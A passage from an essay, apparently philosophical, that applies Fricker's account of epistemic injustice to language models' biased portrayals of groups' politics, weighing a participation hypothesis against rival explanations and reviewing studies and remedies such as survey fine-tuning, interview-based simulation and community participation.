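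A statement such as "Bengali Muslims are to the left of Bengali Hindus" may therefore be roughly true of recent voting in West Bengal and false of Bangladesh for most of its recent history. The religious personas did not specify a country. About three-quarters of Bengali Muslims live in Bangladesh and most Bengali Hindus live in India, so a model that bases its answer on a typical member of each group is comparing people who vote in different elections. Das and colleagues note that they did not test combined identities, such as Bangladeshi Muslims and Indian Hindus. Those combinations matter more for this question than religion or nationality alone.

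### Marginalised where, and by whom

Das and colleagues treat Muslims as the Bengali majority and Hindus as the minority. That is true of Bengali speakers as a whole, but these speakers do not share a parliament, a press or a school system. In West Bengal, Hindus made up 70.5 per cent of the population at the 2011 census and Muslims 27 per cent. Das grew up in Bangladesh in a Hindu family from an underprivileged caste, and his co-author Guha grew up in a Hindu family in India. The study's Hindu persona covers both men, although Hindus are a minority in Bangladesh and the majority in India.

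A group's size does not determine whether it is marginalised in Fricker's sense. Women were marginalised in this sense when Carmita Wood lost her claim, although they were about half of the American population. To apply Clanchy's conditions to Bengali Muslims or Hindus, one has to identify where people developed, or failed to develop, the concept in question, because the marginalisation must have happened there.

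If the concept belongs to Bangladeshi public life, Hindus are the likelier victims. The news agency INP's *Hindu minority watchful as Bangladesh heads to polls* (2026) reports that 13.1 million of the country's 170 million people are Hindu, about 8 per cent. Only 4 per cent of the candidates in the February election came from any minority. The vote followed a series of deadly sectarian attacks, which makes it less likely that Hindus were simply less interested in standing. In West Bengal, the likelier victims are Muslims. Before the 2026 election, officials revising the electoral roll deleted nine million names, and Sen reports that the deletions were disproportionately high in constituencies with many Muslims. Some 2.7 million of the people affected were waiting for a ruling on their status, and most did not get one before polling day. Politics is one of the practices on Fricker's list,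 and these voters did not choose to leave it, although losing a vote is not the same as losing a say in a society's concepts.

Language models are another setting, one in which Bengalis of both religions have a small part. Das and colleagues note in their account of the dataset that Bengali has fewer resources for language technology than other major languages, despite its number of speakers. If GPT-4o's portrayal of Muslims comes from English text about Europe and America, the relevant exclusion may be of Bengalis in general, from both the writing and the companies behind the model. A Muslim in Dhaka can then be marginalised in relation to the software she uses even though she belongs to a dominant group at home.

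Her position would matter most when a model passes her words to someone else. Suppose Farida, a Muslim teacher in Dhaka, writes to a public consultation to ask for more Islamic instruction in state schools, and a model summarises her letter as a request to accommodate a religious minority. A Bangladeshi official would spot the mistake, but a reader at a foreign aid agency might not, and would then misunderstand Farida because the summary called Muslims a minority, which fits London better than Dhaka. If that happened because Bangladeshis had been excluded from making the model and its training text, Farida would have suffered a hermeneutical injustice, even though she belongs to her country's religious majority.

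The same summary could also harm Farida's Hindu pupils, who belong to a minority. A reader who believes the request would protect a minority has less reason to ask how it would affect these children.

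## Whether epistemic injustice explains the associations

Farida's letter raises the questions of why the model treated Muslims in Dhaka as a minority and what was wrong with that. Fricker's account answers both, so they are easy to confuse. Fricker claims that Carmita Wood lacked a concept because men dominated the professions that make shared meanings. This is a causal hypothesis, and historians could show that it is false. Fricker also claims that the gap wronged Wood, which is a moral judgement and needs a different kind of defence.

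### Causes and wrongs

The causal part can be true where nobody has been wronged. Roma have had little part in European journalism. Suppose that a model therefore wrongly describes most Roma as wanting to abolish upper houses of parliament. Unequal participation would explain the mistake, but the mistake would wrong nobody unless it stopped someone from being understood about something that mattered to them.

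Someone can also be wronged as a knower when participation had nothing to do with the model's error. Suppose a programming mistake put the link between being Black and supporting a higher minimum wage into the summary of Denise's letter. If she complains and an aide ignores her because he thinks Black constituents don't understand economics, she still suffers testimonial injustice.

The charge of hermeneutical injustice depends more on causes, because both Fricker and Clanchy require marginalisation to have produced the gap. A critic who cannot show that it did has to drop the charge, but may still have a complaint about prejudice, insult or carelessness.

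### A hypothesis that could fail

Applied to language models, the causal part becomes a participation hypothesis: models misdescribe a group's politics because its members had too small a part in writing the training text and rating the answers. Stated that loosely, it fits almost any error. It becomes testable if it makes three predictions:

1. Errors, measured against surveys, are largest for the groups that had the smallest part in writing and rating.
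2. The errors resemble outsiders' pictures of the group.
3. The errors shrink when developers add text by the group's members, and shrink more than when they add the same amount of outsiders' text about the group.

Researchers would have to measure participation separately from the model's errors, by counting authors and raters. If they inferred a group's exclusion from those errors, the first prediction would be true by definition.

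The hypothesis needs the second prediction to explain the direction of an error. A group's absence may explain why nobody corrected a mistake, but not why the mistake puts the group on the left rather than the right. The hypothesis can explain that only through the beliefs of the people who did write.

The table sets the hypothesis beside four rivals.

| Hypothesis | Errors it predicts | What would count against it |
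|---|---|---|
| Unequal participation | Largest for groups that wrote and rated least, and similar to outsiders' beliefs | Equally large errors about groups that wrote most, or no gain from members' text |
| Exaggeration of real differences | In the right direction but too large, with none where groups agree | A group on the wrong side, or an invented difference |
| Transfer between countries | The same politics for a group wherever its members live | Personas that change correctly with the country |
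| One-sided preference training | A shift in the same direction for every group, and larger errors about groups on the other side | The same errors before preference training |
| Prompts that invite caricature | Large when the prompt singles out the identity, small when it comes up in passing | Errors that stay the same however the prompt introduces the identity |

Transfer between countries is compatible with the participation hypothesis and may be a form of it. A model would be less likely to attribute the politics of a Western minority to Bengali Muslims, as GPT-4o may have done, if Bengalis had written more of its training text. Exaggeration is partly compatible with the hypothesis, since outsiders may exaggerate when they write about a group. But exaggeration also predicts large errors about groups that write a lot about themselves, such as Republicans, which the participation hypothesis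 does not predict.

One-sided preference training competes with the hypothesis only if exclusion did not cause the slant. If raters favour left-wing answers because the company hired hardly any older or religious people, exclusion explains the slant. But if the company wrote the slant into its instructions, different raters would have produced much the same result, so the choice of raters does not explain it. Caricature by prompt is the clearest competitor because it attributes the error to the question. It cannot be the full explanation, since a prompt can only draw out what training has put into the model, but it could explain why tests find large errors that ordinary users never encounter.

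### Looking in the training text

Ordinary stereotypes, such as those about nationality or gender, fairly clearly come from the training text. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. It used pairs of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" instead of "lazy", and tested which one each model rated as more probable. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, the preference for stereotyped sentences formed in roughly the first 7 per cent of the initial training and then changed little. The model also came to favour stereotyped sentences more strongly when the stereotyped words tended to go together more in a sample of the training documents.

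Models from different companies also share many of these associations. *StereoTales* (2026) tested 23 models from ten providers, and a quarter of the harmful associations it found appeared in at least half of the models. It attributes the overlap to shared training data and similar methods of later training.

These results do not show who wrote the text. "Italy" and "lazy" might appear together because Germans were complaining about Italians or because Italians were joking about themselves. Yahia and colleagues did not test political associations either.

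In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify the political slant of samples from six collections of training documents for three families of open models. Most documents had no political slant, but left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by between 1.66 and 6.29 to one. In the largest collection, 3.84 per cent leaned left and 2.17 per cent leaned right.

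Ceron and colleagues then compared the documents' stances on eight policy issues with the models' stances, and found an average correlation of 0.88. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the stances in the four collections used in initial training have an average correlation of 0.96 with each other. A model's stances would therefore probably correlate almost as strongly with a collection it wasn't trained on as with its own training data.

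They also found that the left-leaning documents more often discussed the rights of racial and LGBTQ minorities and the representation of women, while the right-leaning ones more often discussed taxation, gun laws and Christianity. If a model learns political associations the way it learns to link "Italy" with "lazy", it will link minorities with the left and Christians with the right. Neither team tested whether models learn political associations this way. The model would also learn the same links whether Black activists or White columnists had written the documents, so this explanation attributes the associations to the training text without favouring the participation hypothesis.

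One of Yahia and colleagues' comparisons comes closer to testing the participation hypothesis. It covers small models that differed only in their training text, including one trained without Reddit, whose users were mostly male in the survey that Miragoli cites. Without Reddit, the scores for gender stereotypes moved closer to neutral on both tests, as the hypothesis would predict, but the scores for race moved in opposite directions on the two tests. Chance could account for some of these changes, since scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 percentage points among ten other models that differed only in the random numbers used in training.

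### Adding members' own words

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tests the prediction about members' text more directly. It compares two ways of making a small model, Phi-3, answer like members of ten groups, including women, conservatives, Germans and people from the Middle East. One was a persona prompt. The other was OpinionGPT, a set of versions of Phi-3 that other researchers had trained further on Reddit forums where members of a group answer questions. On 193 questions from the World Values Survey, the further training brought the model's answers closer to those of all ten groups, and closer than the persona prompt did for eight of them.

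This supports the prediction, but the comparison lacks a control version trained on the same amount of text about each group written by outsiders, so the improvement may not depend on who wrote the text. The further training also made the answers more varied, which alone could bring them closer to the spread of opinion in a real population.

Members' text made individual answers more accurate, but the model still represented the differences between groups poorly. Among people, groups that score high on one question tend to score high or low on certain others. The correlation with this human pattern was 0.16 for the persona prompts' answers and only 0.09 for OpinionGPT's. The patterns in two random halves of the human sample had a correlation of 0.999.

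OpinionGPT represented older people and people from the Middle East less well than the other groups. Williams and colleagues suggest that Reddit has too little text from these two groups, which would fit the participation hypothesis.

### Before and after preference training

Developers usually train a model on example answers before they begin preference training, and most studies test the two stages together as "post-training". In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) put 46 questions from a 2022 survey of American voters to three open models. They tested a base version of each, which has had only the initial training, and a post-trained version. On their scale, strong Democrats averaged about −3.1. Two of the base models were near the political centre, and the third, Llama 3.1 70B, was at −1.7. After post-training, all three were at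 about −2.75. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also reports that base models in three families were nearly neutral and the post-trained versions leaned left.

In OLMo 3, by contrast, Ceron and colleagues found that the base version already leaned in the same directions as the later versions, but less strongly. Base models often fail to answer a question as asked, and random answers average out near the centre, so a neutral score can hide a leaning. Random answering cannot fully explain the results of Aldahoul and colleagues, because the base models they tested mostly gave the same answers when the options appeared in reverse order. Most likely, the training text supplies some of the leaning and post-training strengthens it. The example answers used for OLMo 3 were the most politically lopsided collection that Ceron and colleagues examined, with more than six left-leaning documents for every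 right-leaning one.

Post-training also makes models more reticent. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), the share of neutral responses rose from 3.1 to 22.1 per cent in Google's Gemma and from 5.1 to 16.2 per cent in Alibaba's Qwen.

A pull to the left cannot by itself explain why a model links an identity with particular political views. If post-training moves every persona two points to the left, the distance between a Black persona and a White one stays the same. The pull would instead produce small errors about groups that are already on the left and large ones about conservatives. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026) found that the model's simulated voters were too Democratic in every state tested. The pull may explain this result, although the way the researchers generated the voters could also be responsible.

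*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) measured the differences between groups in models' survey answers. Base and post-trained versions of three open models answered 59 of Pew's questions about the economy as if they were members of six groups, including Democrats, Protestants and people with high incomes. The base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70 per cent of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them.

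The doubling may come from a loss of variety. Suppose 55 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another support a tax, a difference of 10 points. A model that gives every member their group's most common answer will show 100 per cent support in one group and none in the other. Both majorities are correct, but the difference is ten times too large. By one measure of wording, the post-trained models' answers were 8 to 14 times as similar to each other as the base models' were.

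The post-trained models also contained more accurate information about groups than their role-playing showed. When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked the larger OLMo 3 model to estimate how a group's answers were distributed, its average error was 0.35. When it answered in character, its error was 0.64, worse than the 0.58 from assuming that every answer is equally common. A shortage of members' text would presumably have harmed the estimates too, so for these groups the participation hypothesis does not explain why the model did so much worse in character. But the groups were mostly political and well documented, so the result may not apply to groups that write little.

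Jeoung and colleagues found a similar exaggeration when models placed the American parties. It also appears when models invent people's social circles. In *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026), three models gave Democratic voters too many Democratic contacts and Republican voters too few. For other groups, the size and direction of the errors varied between models, which we would not expect from exaggeration alone.

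Post-training is a less likely source of ordinary stereotypes. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), a study of OpenAI's models, reports that post-training reduced harmful gender stereotypes in every task selected for the comparison. Yahia and colleagues measured modest and mixed changes in smaller models. The preference for stereotypes about professions rose by 14 per cent in OLMo 2 and fell by 9 per cent in Llama 3.2.

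They also scrambled a post-trained model's internal representation of the words naming a group, which disrupted its preference for the stereotype. They then replaced part of the scrambled activity with the model's own original activity or with activity from its base version. Both restored the preference about equally well, so post-training seems to have left the underlying association largely intact.

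### Wording, size and language

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested how the wording of a prompt affected the personas that five open models produced. A prompt could state an identity, as in "You are a Hispanic woman", or suggest it with a name such as "Ms. Garcia". It could also include an interview in which the persona had already answered questions about race and gender. Personas used fewer stereotyped words to describe themselves when the prompt used names or interviews. Hispanic personas sometimes described themselves in a language other than English, but hardly ever when the prompt gave only a name.

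Prompts that single out an identity therefore make caricature more likely, but they are not the only source of error. In OLMo 2 7B, the interview format reduced the average error on survey questions only from 0.14 to 0.12, and differences between groups remained. Grief-Albert and colleagues had their base models continue an interview but instructed their post-trained models to play a part, so some of the doubling they attribute to training may come from the prompts.

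OLMo 2 7B was the best of the five models that Lutz and colleagues tested, and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B matched the survey answers less well than random guessing. If errors came mainly from a shortage of members' text, one might expect larger models to describe small groups better, because they generally retain more rare information. Llama usually identified the majority opinion, but its answers again lacked variety, and in 88 per cent of cases it gave one answer a probability above 99.9 per cent.

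A model's size can affect how widely its personas spread across the political spectrum. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models 200,000 invented personas, described by details such as their work and interests. The personas covered between 14 and 35 per cent of the Political Compass in the smallest models and up to 49 per cent in the largest. Without real people for comparison, we cannot tell whether the larger models were capturing more of human variety or exaggerating it.

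The evidence for transfer between countries is thinner. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025) put the names of 1,319 politicians into the same 450 sentences and asked seven models whether each sentence was positive or negative about the politician. In all six languages tested, the models rated the sentences more positively for politicians of the left and centre than for those of the right and far right. The difference was smaller in Arabic, Chinese and Russian than in English, French and Spanish.

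The exception was Aya Expanse, a multilingual model whose developers relied heavily on text translated from English and other well-resourced languages. It showed stronger biases in Arabic, Chinese and Russian, and Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that the translated text spread them. Translation could plausibly carry one country's assumptions to another, but the study concerned named politicians, not social groups. A more direct test would be to ask a model about Muslims in Chicago and Muslims in Dhaka, then compare its answers with surveys from both cities.

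### White men as a test

White men have had a large part in journalism, law, scholarship and the software industry. If taking part in these fields protects a group from being misdescribed, models should describe white men's politics accurately.

The results do not support this. Gemini 2.0 Flash moved sharply to the right when Löhr and colleagues had it play a White person, and Command R+ portrayed far too many men and White people as conservative when prompts stated the identity. Lutz and colleagues found that survey errors were largest for White personas and smallest for Black ones. In OLMo 2 7B, the average error was 0.16 for White men and 0.12 for Black men.

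The personas' descriptions of themselves followed the opposite pattern. Non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas gave the most stereotyped descriptions, while those of men were among the most varied. This result is partly built into the count of stereotyped words, which treats White people and men as the standard from which others differ. But the measure of variety uses no such standard, and it showed the same pattern. The first prediction therefore fits the self-descriptions reasonably well and the opinions badly.

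Two of the rival explanations could account for the errors about White people's opinions. A general shift to the left would cause larger errors about a group that votes further to the right, whereas exaggeration would make White personas too conservative. Researchers could distinguish the two by checking whether the personas are to the left or the right of real White respondents, since the distance between them alone does not show the direction.

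A defender of the participation hypothesis could reply that White men write a great deal but seldom identify themselves as White men when they do. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson made a similar point to explain why their models' White persona sounded so much like an outsider's imitation. On this revised hypothesis, a model's errors about a group depend on how much of the text that names the group was written by its members. The revision can explain errors about powerful groups, but it implies that such errors can arise without marginalisation, since nobody prevented White men from mentioning their race.

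Suppose Greg, a White man who owns a garage in Denise's town, writes to support the minimum-wage bill, and the office's model records him as opposing it. The model has misread his letter and Denise's for much the same reason. Greg, like Clanchy's Smith, could have suffered a hermeneutical injustice on Clanchy's account but not on Fricker's. The office owes Greg and Denise the same correction, whatever the history behind each error.

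The revised hypothesis also fits poorly with the results for non-binary people. Many of them write openly about being non-binary, so models should describe them fairly well. Yet in the tests by Lutz and colleagues, the self-descriptions of non-binary personas were the most stereotyped and repeatedly mentioned gender and identity. This may be because people tend to name an identity when they are writing about it. Someone who mentions being non-binary in an essay on pronouns may not mention it in a post about mortgages. If so, text written entirely by a group's members could still teach a model a caricature of them.

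### Whether the account explains too much

Critics can object that epistemic injustice does not explain the associations, because it would fit any result. Any error about a weaker group can be redescribed as an injustice, as stereotyping if the model gives the group distinctive politics and as erasure if it gives the group none. The Bengali study came close to doing this when it interpreted its results for the Muslim persona and the other three.

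The participation hypothesis avoids this objection because its predictions could be false, and the case of White men already counts against the first. But its defenders cannot keep revising it after each failure, so they would have to specify in advance which text counts as a group's own and how much improvement they expect from adding it.

A fair test would train three small models identically except for one added set of texts. The first model would get text by members of a group, the second the same amount of text about that group by outsiders, on the same subjects, and the third unrelated text. Researchers would then compare each model's personas with survey answers from the group. If the first model did no better than the second, it would be hard to maintain that the problem was who wrote the text. The experiment looks affordable, since Yahia and colleagues were able to use 25 existing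 small models that differed only in their training text.

No experiment of this kind could refute the moral part of Fricker's account, but that part is limited, because Clanchy's conditions for hermeneutical injustice exclude many errors about weaker groups. For example, a model might overstate by two points how many Hispanic Americans support a wealth tax. Even if that error comes from their exclusion, it need not stop any of them from being understood.

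## What would repair the failure

### Listening for a missing concept

Fricker's remedy for hermeneutical injustice is a virtue in hearers that she calls hermeneutical justice. A hearer with this virtue is alert to the possibility that a speaker sounds confused because shared concepts have a gap, not because she is foolish. The hearer then gives the speaker more credibility to compensate, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The hearer also allows more time, looks for other evidence and reserves judgement if there isn't enough. When Carmita Wood said that her reasons were personal, an official with this virtue would have asked more, perhaps about what had happened at the laboratory or whether other women had left it.

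A language model could imitate some of this. If a benefits office used one to summarise claims, the developer could train it to ask a question when an account fits none of the office's categories, and to pass on the claimant's own words. Adjusting credibility upwards is harder. Fricker reserves it for speakers who are likely to be marginalised, so the model would have to guess who they are, and it might rely on the kind of association that garbled Denise's letter.

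In *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson, "Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions"*, Christman (2012) doubts that the virtue of epistemic justice has any content before a wrong has a name. Until then, hearers cannot tell whether they are misunderstanding someone or listening to special pleading. Christman's example is people who ask surgeons to amputate a healthy limb because it feels alien to them. Whether a surgeon who refuses has failed to understand them depends on how society comes to see such a wish.

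This is a good objection to using the virtue to reach verdicts, but the virtue can still guide how an office handles an account. An official can write down what Wood said and ask more questions without knowing whether anyone has wronged her. A model that reduces her account to "personal reasons" removes the details a later reader would need to find out whether anyone did.

### Changing the institution

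Elizabeth Anderson, in *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions*, compares individual virtue under massive structural injustice to individual charity under mass poverty. Charity helps, but redesigning the economy would be better. Her argument starts from two habits that are innocent in themselves. People favour their own group, and people who spend time together come to see the world alike, which she calls the shared reality bias. If a society also separates advantaged groups from disadvantaged ones, the advantaged may, without behaving badly, be unable to make sense of what the disadvantaged tell them.

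Anderson's remedy is integration. In a lecture reported in the University Times' *CRSP lecturer*, she defined this as people from all walks of life participating fully in the institutions of civil society. They have to meet as equals, without one group dictating how another should behave.

The shared reality bias could explain how a bad summary gets past every check at an AI company. If the engineers, raters and testers all think of Muslims as a minority, the summary of Farida's letter from Dhaka will look right to each of them, however carefully they read it. A colleague from Dhaka would probably notice the mistake. But hiring people in Dhaka to sort answers into categories set in California would not be integration in Anderson's sense, because they could not change the categories.

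Christman agrees with Anderson about institutions but adds that their rules need support from the people who live under them. He partly blames white people who did not share the aims of affirmative action for the trouble with it in the United States. Similarly, a review panel that engineers see as an obstacle will probably have little influence.

Integration alone may also not be enough to produce new concepts. The women who named sexual harassment did so in a group of their own, where they could compare experiences without first convincing the professor's colleagues. Marginalised people may need groups like this as well as membership of mixed institutions.

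### When the old inference wins

Supplying a missing concept does not ensure that anyone will use it. Rebecca Mason argues in *Two Kinds of Unknowing* (2011) that gaps in a dominant group's understanding can persist even when marginalised groups offer alternative interpretations.

The same could happen with the Latter-day Saint who told her employer's chatbot about her calling. A developer could add church documents to the training text until the model defined a calling correctly every time, but the model might still report to her manager that she wanted to change career, because that is what employees usually mean by the word. To check for this error, the developer would have to test the model on messages that use the word without explaining it.

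In Denise's case, the model already has every concept it needs. The developer could train it on sets of letters that make the same argument but state different identities, so that it learns to infer the writer's position from the argument. The developer would then need to test it on letters worded differently from those in training, since Zhou and colleagues found that persona effects measured with one wording often failed to predict those measured with another.

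Even a complete repair would change only the model. An aide who assumes that Black constituents want a higher minimum wage might think an accurate summary of Denise's letter is wrong. Falbo's view that changing such ideas usually takes a social movement would still apply to the aide.

### Using identity or ignoring it

Suppose Amina, a Muslim student in England, asks a chatbot what a political party's student loan plans would mean for her. English student loans charge interest, which many Muslims believe their religion forbids. If the chatbot ignores her religion, it will probably explain the repayments without saying whether the party would offer an interest-free alternative, treating the majority's concerns as everyone's. If it takes her religion into account, it might tell her that the plans conflict with her beliefs, although many Muslim students take out the loans and she may care only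 about the repayments.

Kay and colleagues recommend using data about identity with caution or not at all, but Lockwood (2026) warns in *Equity Bias* that removing race or gender from hiring data can hide unequal treatment that continues through postcodes and schools. These positions are compatible if developers separate the data used to test a chatbot from the data it uses to answer people. For example, testers need to know which students are Muslim to find out whether a chatbot serves them worse than others, but the chatbot can answer them without this information.

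The chatbot could mention interest-free alternatives to every student, since the others lose little by reading one more sentence. But doing this for every concern of every group would make its answers unreadable. It could instead ask Amina what matters to her, or use her religion to add a consideration without drawing a conclusion about her views. It might say that some Muslims avoid loans with interest and others accept them. Even this could bother Amina if she is tired of people bringing up her religion when she asks about money.

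### Training on survey answers

Researchers have tested several ways of improving how models represent groups, and each improves a different kind of representation. To match the spread of opinions in a group, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained four open models on 3,229 of the Pew Research Center's questions. Each training example named one of 22 groups, such as people living in the American South, and gave the share of the group that chose each answer. The training reduced a penalty called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up the following quantity for every possible answer:

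share of people choosing the answer × log(share of people / model's probability)

The penalty is large when many people choose an answer to which the model gives a low probability. If half of a group chooses an answer and the model gives it a probability of 5 per cent, that answer adds 1.15 to the penalty. If the model gives it 40 per cent, the answer adds only 0.11. A model that attributes the same opinion to everyone in a group therefore scores badly.

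Suh and colleagues then tested the models on about 500 other Pew questions. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between real answers and those of Llama 2 7B, the smallest model. The last column gives the estimated distance that chance alone would produce between samples of the same people.

| Group | Before training | After training | Chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 22 groups | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
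| People aged 65 and over | 0.195 | 0.115 | 0.013 |
| Very conservative people | 0.208 | 0.107 | 0.026 |
| Very liberal people | 0.202 | 0.111 | 0.025 |
| People who did not finish high school | 0.161 | 0.101 | 0.043 |

The untrained model was barely better than assuming that every answer was equally common, which gave a distance of 0.178. Suh and colleagues report that training reduced the distance by 32 to 46 per cent across the four models, although their published averages for these questions give 32 to 40 per cent. The models improved by a similar amount on questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

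The improvement for older people is striking because none of the training examples described a group by age. Llama 2 also became better at distinguishing groups. Before training, its answers did not reflect how people with similar levels of education tend to have similar opinions, a weakness that da Silva and colleagues found in much newer models. After training they did, although only two of the six education levels had appeared in the training examples.

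The method has not been tested on combined identities, and all the surveys were American. It also cannot supply a concept the pollsters lacked.

A partial repair can look complete if researchers check only whether a system identifies a group's most common answer, because they may miss how badly it represents everyone else. In the same experiments, Suh and colleagues compared their method with Modular Pluralism, which consults several models, each trained on text associated with a different community. Modular Pluralism failed to identify a group's most common answer 55.6 per cent of the time, compared with 72.7 per cent for prompting alone. But its Wasserstein distance was 0.285, much worse than assuming that every answer was equally common.

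### Interviews instead of labels

A model can also work from what a particular person has said. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested this by simulating 1,052 Americans, each of whom an AI had interviewed for about two hours. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 used different kinds of information to predict their answers to the General Social Survey. The researchers withheld the answers it had to predict.

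| Information about the person | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Demographic profile | 60.4% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |

When asked again two weeks later, participants gave the same answer 79.5 per cent of the time. Choosing the sample's most common answer to each question was right 59.3 per cent of the time, so the demographic profiles added almost no accuracy beyond that.

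Using interviews and surveys together also reduced the simulations' exaggeration of the link between identity and politics, though it remained substantial. The average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26 among the participants, 0.57 in the simulations based on demographic profiles, and 0.38 in those based on both interviews and surveys.

In another test, Park and colleagues compared each simulation with the person it represented and with a prediction based on that person's age, gender, race, ideology and party. Simulations based on a short self-description matched the demographic prediction more often than they matched the person, by 15.6 percentage points. Simulations based on interviews and surveys matched the person more often, by 3.6 points. A short self-description may therefore not be enough to keep a model from stereotyping the person.

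These gains concern individuals and were not equal for every group. Using interviews alone widened the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted racial groups by 1.8 points compared with using demographic profiles. With surveys added, the gap did not widen significantly. People without a high-school diploma made up 2.3 per cent of the sample, against a target of 10.6 per cent, and all the interviews were in English. Several of the researchers have stakes in companies that develop such simulations, though they designed the study and collected the data before founding those companies.

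Interviews let people introduce concepts that a questionnaire leaves out, but the study did not test whether the simulations used those concepts well. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries reduced accuracy only from 69.4 to 68.7 per cent. The improvement therefore came mostly from what people said rather than how they said it, and is not evidence that a simulation sounds like the person.

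Better predictions also increase the temptation to stop asking people. Wang and colleagues cite a warning that when it is easy to predict what people will decide, letting them decide for themselves will seem increasingly burdensome. An office that could predict Denise's opinion accurately might not bother to read her letter.

### Names and ranges of opinion

Wang and colleagues tried to make models sound more like members of a group by replacing labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. Online text more often gives its author's name than the author's race. With names, models answering as Black men and women often came closer to what members of those groups had written, though not in every model. For example, names did not help for Black men in Llama 2. Names helped less with White personas, and they cannot indicate that someone is blind or non-binary. A name can also carry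 its own associations, as when Llama 3.1 portrayed people with "White" names as rabbis.

Wang and colleagues tried to show more of the disagreement within a group by raising GPT-4's temperature, which makes its word choice more random. At a temperature of 1.4, the model produced nonsense, and its answers were still less varied than people's on three of the four measures. Identity labels are unnecessary if the aim is only to collect many different ideas, since personas based on random biographies produced the widest range of answers in three of the four models.

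A chatbot asked about Black Americans and the minimum wage could instead describe the range of opinion directly, giving the survey shares for and against and the reasons people on each side offer. Grief-Albert and colleagues' results support this approach, since the larger OLMo 3 model was more accurate when it estimated a group's answers than when it played a member of it. The shares should still come from a real survey where one exists. Even with such an answer, readers might remember only the group's most distinctive view, as Bordalo and colleagues' account of stereotypes would predict.

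### Who takes part

None of these methods gives a group more say in how developers build a model or which concepts the model uses. On Fricker's definition, a group could therefore remain marginalised even if a model predicted its members' opinions perfectly.

Kay and colleagues propose involving affected groups throughout the process. To study testimonial injustice, for example, researchers would first ask a group's members which popular stories discredit them. They would turn these stories into prompts, test whether a model repeats them, and ask the members to judge how serious the results are. They could also search the training text for similar stories and find which websites publish them most. The group would help define the harm as well as assess it, whereas the raters in most preference training apply someone else's criteria.

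Kay and colleagues accept that participation is still uncommon in the AI industry and may achieve nothing if a company does not want to understand. They therefore also propose changing who controls the data. Communities could decide how others use their writing (data sovereignty), and public trusts could manage shared collections. *Resisting Structural Epistemic Injustice* (Doan, 2018) supports this approach by treating political struggles partly as collective struggles for self-determination in matters of knowledge. A group that can withhold its data has some bargaining power with a developer that could otherwise consult the group and then ignore it.

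Das, Ahmed and Guha likewise call for developers to ground alignment, the adjustment of models to human values, in local context. For Bengali, adding Bengali speakers would not be enough, because a panel recruited in Dhaka would be mostly Muslim, one recruited in Kolkata would be mostly Hindu, and neither could represent Bengalis in general.

One objection to consulting a panel is that no panel can speak for a whole group. Researchers can partly answer this by choosing participants to suit the task. They need a representative sample to find out how opinions are distributed, but to check whether a model understands complaints from a care home, they need residents, even if those residents are not typical of older people. Somebody still has to choose the participants, so developers should publish how they did so and record disagreements instead of forcing a consensus.

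Cost is a weaker objection than it may seem. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, or about $63,000 in all. Randomly removing 80 per cent of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. Suh and colleagues got about three-quarters of their improvement from a quarter of their training data. Cost is a stronger objection for small languages, where there may be no surveys to reuse and few paying customers. Public money may be necessary there, and the trusts that Kay and colleagues propose could help manage what it pays for.

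Participation can also become a burden. Marginalised people often have to keep explaining their situation to others, usually without pay, which philosophers call epistemic exploitation. Kay and colleagues suggest different rates of pay for different kinds of data, which could reward people for expertise that companies now get for nothing. Developers can also get permission to use what a group has already published as a starting point, and let people decline to take part.

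Payment does not cover the corrections that ordinary users make. Whenever Denise corrects a summary of one of her letters, she is doing quality control for her representative's office. If the office fixes only that summary, the next Black business owner who writes will have to complain too. The office could reduce this work for constituents by checking its other summaries for the same mistake when she complains.
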